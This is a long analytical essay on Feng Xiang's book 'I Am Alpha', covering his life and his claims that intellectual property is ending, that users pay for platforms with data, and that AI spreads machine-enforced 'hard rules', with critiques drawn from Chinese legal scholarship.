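# Feng Xiang's "I Am Alpha" (我是阿尔法), essays on law and artificial intelligence

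## The book, its author and its readers

*I Am Alpha: On Law and Artificial Intelligence* (我是阿尔法：论法和人工智能) is a collection of essays by Feng Xiang (冯象), a professor of law at Tsinghua University in Beijing. China University of Political Science and Law Press published it in 2018. The book is in Chinese and also has a Latin title, *Ego Alpha*. Its main subjects are artificial intelligence, the Chinese constitution and intellectual property (legal rights over intangible things such as texts, inventions and brands). Feng argues that intellectual property is failing, that Chinese law should stop copying Western models, and that the state should own AI and share out the wealth it produces.

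English-language readers must rely mostly on one review for the book's contents, Prabhat Katyayan Mishra's *I am Alpha*, on the website of the Harvard-Yenching Institute, where Mishra was a visiting fellow. Feng has also written and lectured on the same subjects, sometimes in English, but those pieces are better evidence of his views than of what the book says.

### Feng Xiang

Feng, born in 1957, studied literature before law. The online biographical note to Feng's *The End of Intellectual Property* (2012) lists a bachelor's in English and American literature from Kunming Teachers College, a master's in the same subject from Peking University, a doctorate in medieval literature from Harvard and a law degree from Yale.

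In a memoir essay, *那生还的和牺牲了的* ("Those Who Survived and Those Who Were Sacrificed"), Feng tells how he turned to law. In 1988 a friend from Wellesley College, who had started law school, spent the summer in the office of Michael Dukakis, then governor of Massachusetts. Her stories of how lawyers manoeuvred inside the state government made Feng wonder whether this "dirty" rule of law was a preview of China's future. He asked a lawyer he knew about applying to law school. The lawyer encouraged him, saying that law had always been a branch of literature, a matter of rhetoric, and that Augustine had made his living from rhetoric before he became a saint. He also lent Feng a volume by Duncan Kennedy, a Harvard professor who had once meant to be a poet and now led critical legal studies, a movement that treats legal doctrine as politics in another form. The idea stayed with Feng, who later gave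 one of his Chinese books, *政法笔记*, an English title that includes the words "Law as Politics".

Feng's standing as an IP lawyer rests on *Intellectual Property in China*, a treatise that appeared under the name Peter Feng. Sweet & Maxwell published it in 1997 and reissued it in an enlarged edition in 2003. Feng was at the University of Hong Kong when Tsinghua began to rebuild its law department, and by 2011 he held Tsinghua's Mei Ru'ao chair, which honours the Chinese judge at the Tokyo war crimes trial. He announces the end of IP after spending years setting out its rules, so he can't be dismissed as ignorant of the law he attacks, though his expertise doesn't make him right.

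Besides working in law, Feng translated *Beowulf* into Chinese, published in 1992. Oxford University Press in Hong Kong published his annotated translation of the Torah, the first five books of the Bible, in 2006, and a mainland edition came out in 2013, according to ideobook's page on *摩西五经*. His translations of the biblical wisdom books and the New Testament followed in 2008 and 2010. In *筆力萬鈞* ("A Pen of Great Force"), a review of the Torah translation, Wang Rengfu joked that translator and text were a marriage between families of equal rank, since the five books are also called "the law" and Feng had doctorates in both law and literature.

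In *误译耶稣* ("Mistranslating Jesus"), a note on translation written on New Year's Day 2012, Feng goes through errors in the Union Version of 1919, long the standard Protestant Bible in Chinese. One concerns the woman whom a crowd wants to stone for adultery. Jesus tells her accusers that whoever is without sin should throw the first stone. In the Union Version, such a person *may* throw it, and Feng objects that the extra word turns a challenge into a conditional permission. He suspects that another error was deliberate. The missionaries rendered the Greek *logos*, "word", as *dao* (道), a term loaded with Chinese philosophy, where Feng prefers the plain *yan* (言). He thinks their choice helped to make Christianity Chinese. His questions about law are closely related, because a foreign rule also changes when it is brought into Chinese, in ways that depend on someone's purposes.

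His politics are just as plain in a piece from about 2011 on the Fangshan District Court in Beijing. The judges there had begun to sort cases at filing and to try mediation before trial. Some legal scholars complained that this distracted courts from their proper work. Feng sided with the judges. He wrote that the people's courts had not moved to Washington or New York, and that the quarrels that reached them were not American. He added that the public will respect procedure only after the courts have delivered justice in substance, and that only jurists get this backwards. A sceptic would reply that procedure is all a litigant has left when the court gets the substance wrong. Mishra reports the same complaint about borrowed standards from the book, where Feng attacks a "colonial" mindset among scholars who blindly adopt Western models.

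### The title

The title comes from the book's epigraph, a line from the Book of Revelation in Latin and Chinese: "I am the Alpha and the Omega", the first and the last. Mishra takes it to mean that AI is both the start of a new era and a possible end for older systems of law. The title includes only "Alpha" and leaves open who is speaking. The speaker in Revelation is God, but Feng may be giving God's words to a machine.

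The title would probably also have reminded a Chinese reader in 2018 of AlphaGo, the Google program that won the first three games of a five-game match against the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. *A'erfa* (阿尔法), the Chinese for "alpha", was part of the press's name for the program. Go is an ancient Chinese game, and Slate's *Be Like Lee* (2016) recalled that many people had thought it too complicated, and too human, for a computer to master. One Chinese fan who watched the first game online for hours wrote in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao's *古典的胜利* (2016) ("The Victory of the Classical") that his compatriots had treated the program as an old empire treats a young invader, with baseless arrogance and then, very quickly, baseless surrender. In 2017 AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, the reigning world champion. McFadden (2017), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Google's AlphaGo*, distinguished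 this result sharply from the 1997 defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which owed much to brute calculation.

The title's echo of AlphaGo may be deliberate, since an accidental one would be odd in a book about AI, but the evidence is circumstantial. Mishra mentions only Revelation. Feng discussed AlphaGo in a public lecture in Shanghai in April 2019, which Wenhui Bao reported in *人工智能让我们害怕什么？* ("What About AI Makes Us Afraid?") (Feng 2019). He said that the team behind the program wanted to replace human intelligence. In the newspaper's account, he did not connect AlphaGo with the title of his book.

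### What is in it

Mishra goes through the book in order but doesn't list the essays, date them or say where they were first published. Mishra also numbers the chapters inconsistently, calling the one after the second "the next chapter" and the one after that "the third".

| Mishra's label | Subject |
|---|---|
| Preface | The clash between revolutionary ideals of collective ownership and Western-style IP |
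| First chapter | A semi-autobiographical tale |
| Second chapter | What globalisation, the internet and "disruptive innovation" have done to IP law |
| "The next chapter" | China's incomplete legal reforms, its "constitutional voids" and its imitation of the West |
| "The third chapter" | IP as a peacock's tail, a matter of prestige more than use |
| "The following chapter" | How hard it is in China to hold the executive to account and to review laws in court |
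| "The last chapter" | AI, the future of justice and a world of shared abundance |

That makes a preface and six chapters, if Mishra skipped none. The last chapter is entirely about AI. Two chapters and much of the preface cover intellectual property, and another two chapters cover the constitution and legal reform. The subtitle's order, law before AI, is about right, and readers interested mainly in AI will find a good deal about trademarks and courts.

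Two of these chapters are closely related to Feng's other writings. The second chapter shares its subject and vocabulary with *The End of Intellectual Property*. In that paper, Feng applies the term "disruptive innovation" to the internet and to outsourcing. He takes the term from the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who used it for a cheap, simple product that improves until it displaces the established one. Feng finished the English text in September 2011 and delivered it as a keynote at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan that November. The journal *International Critical Thought* published it in March 2012. A Chinese version has a subtitle about challenges beyond the "China model".

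The chapter on holding the executive to account resembles an interview, *宪法宣誓，人民监督* ("The Constitutional Oath and the People's Supervision"), which Feng gave for the twentieth anniversary of Tsinghua's new law school. The interview opens with the text of the oath in which officials swear loyalty to the constitution and accept the supervision of the people. Either piece may be in the book, in its original form or revised, but a shared subject does not prove it, because Feng returned to the same themes many times.

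### The opening chapter and the style

The first chapter is a story, which Mishra describes as a semi-autobiographical tale of resilience against adversity. Mishra writes that its vivid narrative grounds abstract ideas about justice and law. The review does not retell the plot.

Feng's life offers material for such a tale. In the memoir about Harvard he mentions an old comrade from his time as an "educated youth", one of the millions of young city people whom the Chinese government sent to live and work in the countryside under Mao. He closes the preface to his New Testament, from March 2010, with a dedication in which he looks back nearly forty years to days of shared poverty and blessing, and calls on Ailao, a mountain range in Yunnan, as witness. He writes of a lowly man who has gone missing, and of how many times "Caesar's law" condemned him, but doesn't explain who the man was. The first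 chapter of *I Am Alpha* may return to those years, but this is a guess.

A postscript of September 2015 to Feng's revised translation of the wisdom books shows how he mixes autobiography with allegory. In less than a page, and without explaining what it means, he tells of a man he calls "the one who sees his shortcomings", who walks alone at night through the smog on the Tsinghua campus. A red light strikes the man's face, and he is in the sixth chapter of Isaiah, before God's throne, where a burning angel touches the prophet's lips with a live coal. God sends him to a people who will hear and not understand. He wakes in the morning to the song of the Young Pioneers, with cars queuing outside the primary school. He finds a pale tree stump by a ruined wall, which recalls the stump at the end of Isaiah's vision, sits down and starts to revise.

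He writes about law in much the same way. In *The End of Intellectual Property* pirated copies have become "our daily bread", a phrase from the Lord's Prayer, and investors gather around cheap manufacturing like the vultures around the corpse in Matthew's gospel. Feng ends with St Paul, who persecuted the followers of Jesus until a vision on the road to Damascus converted him. Paul then dropped circumcision and the food laws so that gentiles could join the new faith. Feng calls this a "disruptive innovation" and asks whether IP law is on its own road to Damascus. The comparison is memorable and makes clear that a law may have to give up some of its strictness to spread. But a lawyer can't learn from it which rights would survive the conversion, or for how long.

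Feng's rudeness is part of the book's pleasure. When the interviewers for the Tsinghua anniversary speak of the law school's "restoration", he objects to the word because it suggests the recovery of something good. He tells them that the old Tsinghua was brilliant but that law held it back. He then reads out what students at the wartime university Tsinghua formed with two others had said about their law teachers, most of whom they found uniquely boring. In *新秋菊* ("The New Qiu Ju"), closing remarks to a conference of legal scholars, he compares the modern campus to a new village with polluted soil and water, where groups of men in suits come and go and everything smells of money.

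### Reception

In the review, Mishra praises the book's range across law, literature, philosophy and history, and the way Feng connects old disputes about law to new ones about machines. But Mishra finds that the poetic language and the mix of disciplines produce "a fragmented narrative devoid of a cohesive central argument", and finds a "naive sanguinity" in the proposal that the state should own AI. Mishra still concludes that the book is "profound and ingenious", recommending it to readers who like provocation and advising against it for those who want a systematic or technical treatment.

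The charge of fragmentation is believable, given how Feng writes elsewhere, but Mishra's own summary weakens it. Mishra calls the second chapter "key to Feng's overall thesis", which implies that there is one, and objections to private monopoly appear in the preface, both IP chapters and the chapter on AI. The book seems to have a position but to lack a sustained argument for it, with the steps in order and the objections answered. Collected essays often have this fault, but it matters more here because what Feng wants, from looser IP to public ownership of AI, would change a great deal of law.

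Apart from the epigraph, Mishra's review quotes only a phrase or two of the book, so a reader cannot check its judgement of the prose or the logic against the text. The review's one full-sentence quotation on AI, about an oligopoly of "data billionaires", comes from Feng's 2018 English article *AI Will Spell the End of Capitalism*, not from the book.

There is little evidence of readers other than Mishra. A short search found no Chinese review of *I Am Alpha*, no reader ratings and no scholarly citations. Chinese journals and book sites are hard to search from outside China, so this doesn't show that the book went unread, but nothing suggests that it was influential either. Feng himself had an audience. The questioners at the Shanghai lecture in 2019 included a magazine editor, a school physics teacher and a researcher from an institute of applied physics, and one graduate student already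 knew his view that AI would lead humanity to communism. None of them mentions the book in the newspaper's report.

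## Why Feng thinks intellectual property is ending

Feng's fullest case against intellectual property is *The End of Intellectual Property*, and the second chapter of *I Am Alpha* is probably a version of it. The two share a subject and vocabulary, and Feng seems to have had a Chinese text of the article ready before the book came out, since the website ideobook carries the opening of one among posts from about 2016. But the chapter and the article may differ. Mishra lists open-source software among the chapter's examples and reports a call to fit IP law to "open innovation". The English article doesn't mention open-source software and is much vaguer about reform. Feng may have revised the article for the book, or Mishra may have tidied up the chapter's argument when describing it.

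The article's argument has five steps:

1. People everywhere infringe IP rights.
2. The usual explanations for this in China are wrong.
3. China adopted IP law in order to bring back private property.
4. The internet and outsourcing then made copying cheap.
5. Loose enforcement is now a competitive advantage, so stricter countries will have to loosen theirs.

Feng's claim is narrower than his title. He writes that only the form of IP that law schools teach and trade treaties require has ended. He expects "lower IPR forms", meaning looser intellectual property rights, to replace it.

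### Fake shops and unverifiable losses

Feng begins by saying that hardly anyone gets through a working day or a day off without breaking some IP rule, whether by running a program, buying a handbag or sharing a song. His main Chinese example is a BBC report from August 2011 that officials in Kunming, in the southwest, had closed 22 fake Apple shops after a foreign tourist noticed oddities in the layout of one. Feng predicts that others will soon open nearby, because consumers want them. He may well have been right, but he offers no evidence, and the story itself seems to show officials enforcing IP law.

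He also cites the US International Trade Commission. By his account of its figures, infringement in China cost the American copyright and software industry $48 billion in 2009 and led to the loss of 2.1 million American jobs. Feng calls such statistics unverifiable and thinks it absurd to assume, as they do, that people in China could and would pay American prices. Even so, he argues that if the figures are true, anyone still trying to enforce IP is "beating a dead horse". But even if many people break a rule and cause large losses, the rule may still work on everyone else. Shoplifters cost shops a great deal, and most customers still pay. Feng would need to show that IP owners were earning less than before, and he doesn't try.

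Feng makes a better point about who does the copying. Many of the infringers in China, he writes, are manufacturers to whom American, European and Japanese companies have outsourced work, or those manufacturers' suppliers and subsidiaries. The foreign companies went there partly because IP costs were lower. They were attracted by what Feng calls "lower forms of rule of law" (*di fazhi*), a legal system that enforces its rules, especially IP rules, loosely by Western standards. So the companies that complain about Chinese piracy also profit from the conditions that allow it.

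### The explanations Feng rejects

Many commentators expected piracy in China to decline once the country had a developed market economy, because its own companies would then have inventions and brands to protect and would demand stricter law. Feng answers that the private sector already produced 70% of China's GDP, yet piracy was flourishing more than ever. He also calls the theory circular, because it assumes that strict IP and advanced development go together. The facts he cites damage the theory less than he thinks, because it is about what happens eventually, and a decade of widespread piracy would not refute it. The theory also predicts that China will tighten its rules, which is the opposite of Feng's prediction.

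Others blamed Chinese culture. Feng replies that if anything in China's past taught people to resist private ownership of names and inventions, it was socialism, under which the state owned many of them. But China had largely given up socialism, so the resistance should have faded. He also warns that if a society's traditions excuse it from IP rules, any country can claim an exemption, and no one can fairly demand that it change its culture.

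Feng also rejects the remaining explanation, weak institutions. He quotes a long list of obstacles to the rule of law from Randall Peerenboom, a scholar of Chinese law, and objects that the items contradict each other. For example, the list includes both a culture of deference to authority and fragmented authority. But a country can easily have both, since a factory owner may defer to the mayor while the mayor ignores Beijing. Showing that the list is untidy doesn't show that any item on it is false. Feng also doesn't explain why a fake shop should be as easy to run under a strong court as under a weak one.

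### How IP brought property back

Feng thinks China adopted intellectual property law for political reasons. He borrows from the legal theorist Peter Drahos the idea that IP mainly lets private owners capture "abstract objects", and applies it to China's reforms. A central trademark register of March 1983 replaced the brands that regions and government departments had assigned to goods. The patent system of April 1985 helped to break up the socialist work unit, the organisation that employed people and ran much of their lives. Research done there could now count as work for an employer. Copyright followed in June 1990, by Feng's dating, and also covered earlier works. In his view this forced people to rewrite the history of the revolution in the language of private property. These reforms all came before China had systematic codes of contract, tort or property.

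The ballet *The Red Detachment of Women* is a good example. In *昔日“琼花”，今日“秋菊”* ("Yesterday's Qionghua, Today's Qiu Ju"), Su Li (2018), a law professor at Peking University, says the National Ballet created it in 1964 from a film scripted by Liang Xin. After China got its copyright law, which Su Li dates to 1991, the company approached Liang, and in June 1993 it signed an agreement that Liang's lawyer had drafted. A dispute still followed. Su Li thinks the law gives too much weight to the writer and too little to the teams who made the film and the ballet. So many people contribute to a ballet that if each held a separate right, they could block one another and nobody could perform it. Economists call this the tragedy of the anticommons. Su Li would presume that the company owns the ballet, as with films, and would consider exempting it from paying the original author.

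The case supports Feng's history because a socialist company had to deal with one writer's claim over a work that predated the law. But it counts against his idea that IP law had no practical effect, because the company went to Liang voluntarily. Su Li also wants to divide the rights more sensibly, which doesn't imply that they will end. And Feng's history, even if correct, explains only why IP came to China. He needs the internet and outsourcing to explain its decline.

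### Cheap copies

Feng's model is disruptive innovation. In the *Harvard Magazine* article he quotes, Christensen and Michael Horn stress that the first customers for such an innovation are people who would otherwise have nothing. Under this model, a student who could never have bought a program takes a free copy. As copies become easier to find and use, people who could afford the program stop paying too.

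Feng recalls that before the photocopier, the best way to make many copies of a book was by mimeograph, a stencil duplicator that took skill and patience to use. Only a few businesses could pirate on any scale, so copyright owners had few people to watch. Now anyone can do it on a phone. Outsourcing had a similar effect on patents and brands. From the late 1990s, engineers, car designers and pharmaceutical scientists from rich countries went to work in emerging economies. The gap in technology narrowed, and imitations became cheap and sometimes good.

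This description of copying is hard to dispute, and Feng was not the first to offer it. John Perry Barlow's earlier essay *The Economy of Ideas*, in the extract given by Elon University, already treats copyright and patent as dead and complains of people trying "to uphold by force what can no longer be upheld by popular consent". But the comparison with disruptive innovation overlooks the fact that a pirated film can't exist until somebody has paid to make the original, while a cheap new product can outlive the one it competes with.

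Francis Gurry (2013), then head of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for IP, gives the standard answer to who pays for the first copy in *知识产权的作用再思考* ("Rethinking the Role of Intellectual Property"). He tells the story of Columba, a sixth-century Irish monk who copied a book that Finnian had lent him. Columba argued before the king that copying had not harmed the book. The king ruled that the copy belongs to the original as the calf belongs to the cow. Columba was right that one reader takes nothing from another, but someone spent time and money on the book, and an exclusive right lets that person sell access to it. Feng mentions the official aim of promoting the arts and sciences, but only to say that IP mostly serves another purpose. He proposes no other way to pay for the first copy.

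In the year Feng wrote his article, Wang Taiping (2011) drew a more careful conclusion from the same digital pressures in *知识产权制度的未来* ("The Future of the Intellectual Property System"). Wang agrees that these pressures have exposed defects that IP always had and have put it in an unprecedented crisis. But Wang expects IP to survive as one system among several, because different kinds of knowledge need different incentives. Cheap copying supports this conclusion much better than it supports the end of IP, since a film that cost a fortune and a song recorded in a bedroom don't need the same protection.

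The industries that depend on copyright have not collapsed either. Sun Yuanzhao (2020), in comments on China's draft copyright amendments, reports that these industries added 6.63 trillion yuan to the Chinese economy in 2018, up 9% in a year, and made up 7.37% of GDP. The comparable share for America's core copyright industries in 2017 was 6.85%. These figures don't measure how much of the output depended on enforcement. Feng could even cite the growth as support, since he thinks loose rules are good for business. Still, Sun treats the size of the industry as a reason to improve protection, which is what the commentators Feng dismissed had expected.

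### Will strict countries loosen their rules?

Feng's boldest argument extends his point about cheap copying to competition between countries. He argues that China grew quickly because weak IP enforcement made it easier for its companies to imitate and improve on products. As emerging economies take more of the market, he says, countries with a "higher" rule of law will have to loosen their IP enforcement to match them on cost and quality. He concludes that global capitalism is now in conflict with the IP system its defenders built.

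But the advantage depends on other countries keeping strict rules. A company that copies freely gains most when someone else is still paying for research. If every country loosened its rules, there would be less to copy and no one to undercut. A country that has caught up also has its own inventions, which others could copy. China's growth had many causes, and Feng doesn't try to separate the effect of loose IP rules from the rest.

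Chinese law soon began moving in the opposite direction. Jiang Ge (2015), in *著作权法与专利法中“惩罚性赔偿”之非惩罚性* ("The Non-Punitive Nature of 'Punitive Damages' in Copyright and Patent Law"), describes draft revisions that would let courts award three times the normal damages. By then, Jiang writes, hardly anyone opposed the change. Jiang also supports higher damages, but fears that courts will use them to punish. Inventors build on earlier inventions, and it is hard to tell exactly what a patent covers, so heavy penalties may deter later inventors. Jiang would therefore make the increase depend on how much the infringer had added. Feng is right that imitation and innovation are hard to tell apart, but courts can take this into account and still enforce intellectual property rights.

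China's specialised IP courts are another sign that IP protection is tightening. So is the *WIPO Collection of Leading Judgments on Intellectual Property Rights*, covering 2011 to 2018, which China's Supreme People's Court published with WIPO. The court probably wouldn't publicise its IP judgments abroad if it were letting IP protection lapse. But leading cases are weak evidence about ordinary ones, and a small business with a stolen design may still find that suing isn't worth the money.

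Competition alone has not freed the emerging economies from the treaties either. Freeman, in *A BRICS Intellectual Property Policy*, argues that Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa need a policy of their own, outside the rules of WIPO and the World Trade Organization. Feng wrote as if these countries had already rejected the system in practice. Freeman's proposal would require their governments to reject it in law, which is much harder. Yu Shengfeng, then a doctoral student in law at Feng's university, reverses Feng's thesis in *全球信息化秩序下的法律革命* ("Legal Revolution under the Global Information Order"), arguing that IP becomes a core branch of law as information becomes the main form of capital. Chinese legislation supports Yu's view more than Feng's.

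### St Paul and the peacock

Feng rejects the Western complaint that China has failed to meet a universal standard, and he is just as impatient with those who defend a special "China model". He turns instead to the comparison with St Paul, who spared gentile converts the stricter rules of the Mosaic law while Jewish Christians could go on keeping them. Feng quotes the passage in First Corinthians where Paul says he becomes "all things to all men" in order to save some of them. By this analogy, IP law should have room both for countries that enforce it strictly and for those that hardly do, under one common faith. Without that faith, Feng warns, the law will break up into national exceptions.

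The analogy has a drawback that Feng, a Bible scholar, knows well. In *Mistranslating Jesus* he writes that Jesus, unlike Paul, respected the authority of the Mosaic law, and that Paul's universal religion came to demonise the believers who held to it. If IP were reformed, the counterparts of those believers would be the authors and inventors who live by their rights. Feng does not say what the reformed system would owe them.

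The book's other image for IP is the peacock's tail, which stands for prestige. Mishra reports that Feng also criticizes IP in that chapter for stifling innovation and helping monopolies. Biologists usually explain the peacock's heavy, conspicuous tail by its effect on peahens. Likewise, a company may collect patents to impress investors, and a government may count them to impress other governments. In the 2012 article, Feng hints at the same idea when he suggests leaving "genuine" goods to the rich as a mark of status.

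This makes China's patent filings a poor test of Feng's thesis. Filings could rise because the country had come to rely on IP, or because it was filing more patents for show. It would be more useful to know how many patents their owners license, use in products or defend in court. The image of the peacock's tail is also hard to reconcile with the charge of monopoly, because a patent that keeps competitors out of a market helps its owner, even if it harms everyone else, while a tail that was only for show would be a burden.

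### Paying with data

By the time of his Shanghai lecture in April 2019, Feng had found a new challenge to IP in the way AI companies do business. Wenhui Bao reports him as saying that IP owners forbid people to use something unless they pay, while the big platforms offer their services free, or almost free, and take personal data in return.

The user of a free map app has to accept the company's terms before the app will open, an example of what Feng calls a hard rule. The app then records where the user goes and what they look for. The company puts this data into a database, uses it to improve its maps, and sells some of it, perhaps to a café chain that wants to know who walks past. The user provides more data the next time they open the app. Feng sees this as an ordinary exchange in which each side gives something of value. Lawyers had not settled who owned the data, and he thought legislation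 might come soon. But he argued that data is already property and lacks only explicit protection, because people trade it countless times a day.

He is right about the payment. His step from payment to property is weaker, because people sell many things that are not property, such as an hour's work. The user of the map app also can't keep others from using the data, as an owner normally can. The phone's maker may hold a record of the same journey, and the user has no way to recall either copy. The company can keep its database secret, and trade secrets are on Gurry's list of IP rights, so the data works like property mainly for the company. Feng asks whether the data doesn't really belong to each of us, and says that Facebook could not operate if it did, because the company would need contracts with hundreds of millions of people. But by his own description, users who click "agree" have already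 made a contract, so owning the data would matter only if it let them bargain over the price.

The reversal of IP is therefore only partial. The map company doesn't charge its users, but it can still use copyright in its code and a trademark in its name against a competitor. In *人工智能时代的范式转移与法律变革* ("Paradigm Shift and Legal Change in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), Yu Chengfeng (2019) argues that AI and blockchain, a technology for shared digital records, have turned attention and creditworthiness into goods that companies can trade in bulk. Yet in Yu's account, the information giants still dominate the market on a legal platform built largely from IP.

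Users lose their privacy. Feng points out that the Chinese word for it, *yinsi* (隐私), joins "hidden" to "private", and that a life which machines record can no longer be hidden. He cites Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, as asking why anyone needs privacy when customers happily give it up for convenience. But customers also give up other people's privacy, since anyone who lets an app read an address book hands over the details of friends who never agreed to it. Governments collect data too, and Feng credits the cameras on Chinese city streets, one every 50 metres, with a sharp fall in violent crime, though he concedes that this may be unsettling. Nationalising data, as he prefers, would change who holds the records but would not restore privacy.

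### Copyright and AI

Feng's bargain also fails to cover people who never used the service. A novelist whose books an AI company copies to train a model has not swapped them for a free app. The novelist does have copyright, the law that Feng had declared finished. Disputes over AI training are a harder test of his thesis than pirated films, because the copier is a rich company that the copyright owner can find and sue.

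A ruling or law that let companies train on protected works without permission would support Feng's argument, especially if judges or legislators justified it by competition with other countries. A settlement in which a company paid authors would weaken his argument, though less so if the money went only to publishers who could afford to sue. If the users or makers of AI can claim copyright in the works it generates, IP will spread to a huge number of new texts and pictures. If nobody can, much of what people read and look at may belong to no one, which would be closer to the future Feng wanted than anything piracy achieved.

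Feng had shifted his position by 2019. In Shanghai he called IP a very effective means of competition, because a company can sue a rival and make it pay or give in. He also warned of a future in which corporate IP monopolies dominate people's lives. This is compatible with his claim that IP is ending only if IP no longer restrains private users with phones, who are seldom worth suing, but still restrains companies with money and a reputation to lose. Feng never states this more modest thesis, but his evidence on cheap copying supports it, and it is consistent with his insight that people now give their data instead of money. His forecast that strict countries would have to copy China's loose enforcement fails, because China was already preparing to make its own law stricter.

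## Rules made by machines, and what they leave to judges and lawyers

Feng thinks IP law is failing because anyone with a phone can break it. Wenhui Bao reported that in an April 2019 lecture in Shanghai, he also described rules that people can hardly break, and said he expected AI to spread them. Mishra's review doesn't mention this distinction between hard and soft rules, so it may not be in the book.

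### The barrier and the button

One of Feng's examples is the iron railing down the middle of many Chinese roads. A painted line serves the same purpose, but it is a soft rule because it works only on drivers who know the rule and choose to obey it or fear a fine. The railing is a hard rule and works on everyone, including drivers who have never read the traffic law. Feng takes the railings as a sign that soft rules had failed. He says the government had other ways to bring order to the traffic, but none as convenient or cheap.

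His other example is the smartphone, whose user must press "agree" or "cancel". Feng calls this a standard-form contract, which one side writes and the other accepts, either after weighing the drawbacks or because they have no choice. Insurers and railways used such contracts long before phones existed, though Feng says they were rare in the past. People now accept many more of them, and the device itself enforces some of the terms.

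The railing and the button differ more than Feng allows. No driver can steer through the railing, but the user can press "cancel", though the phone will then do very little. Even after agreeing, the user can still break most of the terms, for example by taking a screenshot of an app's maps despite a clause against copying them. Feng therefore uses "hard" both for a rule that is physically impossible to break and for an agreement that is impractical to refuse. A legislature can forbid such an agreement, and China partly did so in 2021, when Article 16 of its Personal Information Protection Law barred companies from refusing service to people who withhold personal data, unless the service needs the data.

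Hard rules might even rescue intellectual property. Yu Chengfeng (2018), in *法律的“死亡”* ("The 'Death' of Law"), draws on the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig, who argued that technology would let copyright owners set their own terms and control each use of a work. In this account, the law allowed fair use partly because it was hard to meter and charge for every use. A film that plays only inside a subscriber's app can still be pirated, but many viewers won't take the trouble. Feng leaves this kind of technical control out of his case for the end of IP.

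### Who writes the rules

Feng says a hard rule can work without the government teaching people the law, writers and film-makers spreading the message, or anyone consulting the public beforehand. In China, he says, laws should pass through the people's congresses on democratic principles, or come from government departments as regulations, but hard rules come mainly from companies, which impose them through devices. He concludes that AI is shifting the whole legal system towards hard rules and making capital too powerful, because a legislature has to respond to what people want while a company writes rules that raise its profits. He likens the danger to the Wall Street crisis of a decade earlier but doesn't explain the connection.

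In this argument, Feng confuses how a rule works with who wrote it. The government puts up the railings, so even his own example of a hard rule doesn't come from a company. A statute requiring every new car to have a device that holds it to the speed limit would be a harder case for him. The driver couldn't speed, so the rule would be as hard as a railing, but a legislature would have written it and could debate it in public and repeal it later.

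| | The state writes it | A company writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | A road railing, a compulsory speed limiter | An app that won't open until the user agrees |
| Soft | An ordinary speed limit | A clause against copying the app's maps |

Feng's complaint about democracy fits the app much better than the limiter. But the legislature doesn't write all of the limiter's rule. The carmaker's engineers have to decide what the car does when its map is out of date, when a tree hides the sign, or when the driver needs to accelerate out of a lorry's way, and they do so in code that few legislators will ever read. The statute is still a soft rule for the carmaker, which can break it if it is willing to risk a penalty. So Feng is partly right about the limiter too, because a hard rule gives power over the details to whoever builds the device. A government could require carmakers to publish the code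 and let outsiders test it before the cars go on sale. A hard rule works without public consultation, as Feng says, but the public may still have a right to be consulted.

The limiter also takes away the driver's chance to explain. Someone who speeds to hospital with a badly injured passenger breaks a soft rule and can give a judge the reason afterwards. The limiter prevents the offence, so there is no hearing. Chen Hung-Ju (2022), in *法律人工智慧的法哲學反省* ("A Legal-Philosophical Reflection on Legal AI"), warns that very efficient enforcement may reduce people's room for moral judgement and interfere with how they rank their reasons for acting. Yu quotes Lessig's remark that freedom comes from keeping regulation expensive. But the people whom a speeding driver might have killed also have a claim. A limiter with an emergency override that records each use would partly meet both concerns.

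Ma Changshan (2018), in *智能互联网时代的法律变革* ("Legal Change in the Age of the Smart Internet"), finds that existing law doesn't easily cover a world run by algorithms and recommends new kinds of regulation by code. Feng asks for government supervision and self-discipline in the industry, and he doesn't propose to abolish hard rules.

The Chinese state has since become more active in AI lawmaking. According to *中国人工智能立法* (2026) ("AI Legislation in China"), a comment in the June issue of the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, China has committed to more research on AI legislation and to drafting a law. The comment recommends that lawmakers fit the rules to what a system can do and where people use it, rather than simply work through a list of risks. Such a law would address part of Feng's complaint, but companies would still write the code that carries it out.

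### Laws that only machines can follow

Feng also predicts that when machines take part in legislation on a large scale, each machine will make the rules endlessly more complicated, until people can no longer sort them out and only another machine can contend with them. He doesn't explain why machines would do this.

Yu, whose article came out a year before Feng's lecture, offers a possible reason. A printed statute has to be general because a legislature can't issue a new version for every person and situation. A computer can derive "small laws" for particular settings from large amounts of data and revise them as more data comes in. Yu sees an early sign of this in Germany's experimental statutes, which expire on a set date and require an evaluation. If every setting had its own changing rules, nobody could read them all.

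Yu argues more broadly that law may "die" because its special function is *not* to learn. If a borrower fails to repay a loan, a court orders the borrower to pay rather than concluding that loans are less binding than it had thought. Yu calls this "deep non-learning", a play on "deep learning", and draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's idea that law keeps expectations stable even when people disappoint them. Someone also has to end a dispute when the evidence doesn't settle it. In an old Chinese story that Yu quotes, the judge Gao Yao left doubtful cases to a goat, which butted the guilty and spared the innocent.

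Machine learning, by contrast, keeps adjusting to new information. Yu describes how it could gradually displace law. Ordinary law makes people afraid to break it, while code in a self-driving car makes them unable to speed or drive drunk. A smart contract, a program that carries out a deal once its conditions are met, goes further and leaves no role for the law. Law as we know it would end when new rules followed problems instantly.

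Feng and Yu have different dangers in mind. A railing doesn't adapt, while Yu's "small laws" keep changing. An app can combine the two dangers, since the user can't refuse its terms and the company can change them overnight. Feng's prediction about complexity also strengthens his point about hard rules, though he doesn't make the connection. People can't obey a rule they can't understand, so a law too complicated to read would fail as a soft rule, and the government would have to build it into devices.

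But few taxpayers can already read a tax code, and many rely on an accountant or a program. A machine that drafts laws can also shorten them, find contradictions and explain a clause to the person it affects. Whether it does so depends on who uses it and why. A company with better machines than its opponents might prefer rules that only it can follow, and in that case Feng's prediction is plausible.

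Yu's prediction also has a gap. A smart contract can release the money for a flat on the right day, but it can't easily detect whether the seller hid the damp. Yu asks how a programmer could put ideas such as fault and fairness into code, though he cites researchers who think it possible. In a later article, *法律人工智能新范式* ("A New Paradigm for Legal AI", 2024), he recommends combining fixed norms with openness to new data, an approach under which law would survive.

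### Would Feng accept a machine judge?

The text of the book's last chapter is not available. Mishra writes in a review that the chapter places AI in a debate about the future of justice and prepares for the end of human exceptionalism in intelligence. Mishra doesn't say whether Feng expects, wants or opposes machine judges, and doesn't discuss the work of lawyers.

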